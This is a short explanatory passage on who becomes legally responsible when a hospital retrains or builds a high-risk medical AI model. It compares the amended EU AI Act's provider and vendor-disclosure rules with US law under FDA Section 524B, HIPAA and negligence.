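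If a hospital buys a high-risk model and substantially modifies it, perhaps by retraining it on local scans outside the vendor's plan, the hospital can become legally responsible as its new provider. The amended Act then requires the original vendor to share technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give the hospital access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing to provide the information a maker needs, but most free, open-source components are exempt, so a developer who downloads a public pretrained network may get no help finding out what data it was trained on.

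US law is less clear. Section 524B applies to whoever submits a device to FDA, so it doesn't cover a hospital that builds a model for its own use and never submits it. The hospital still has to protect patient data under HIPAA and could face a negligence claim if the model harms someone. In practice, the hospital's managers would have to decide who approves new training data, who tests each version and who can switch the model off.
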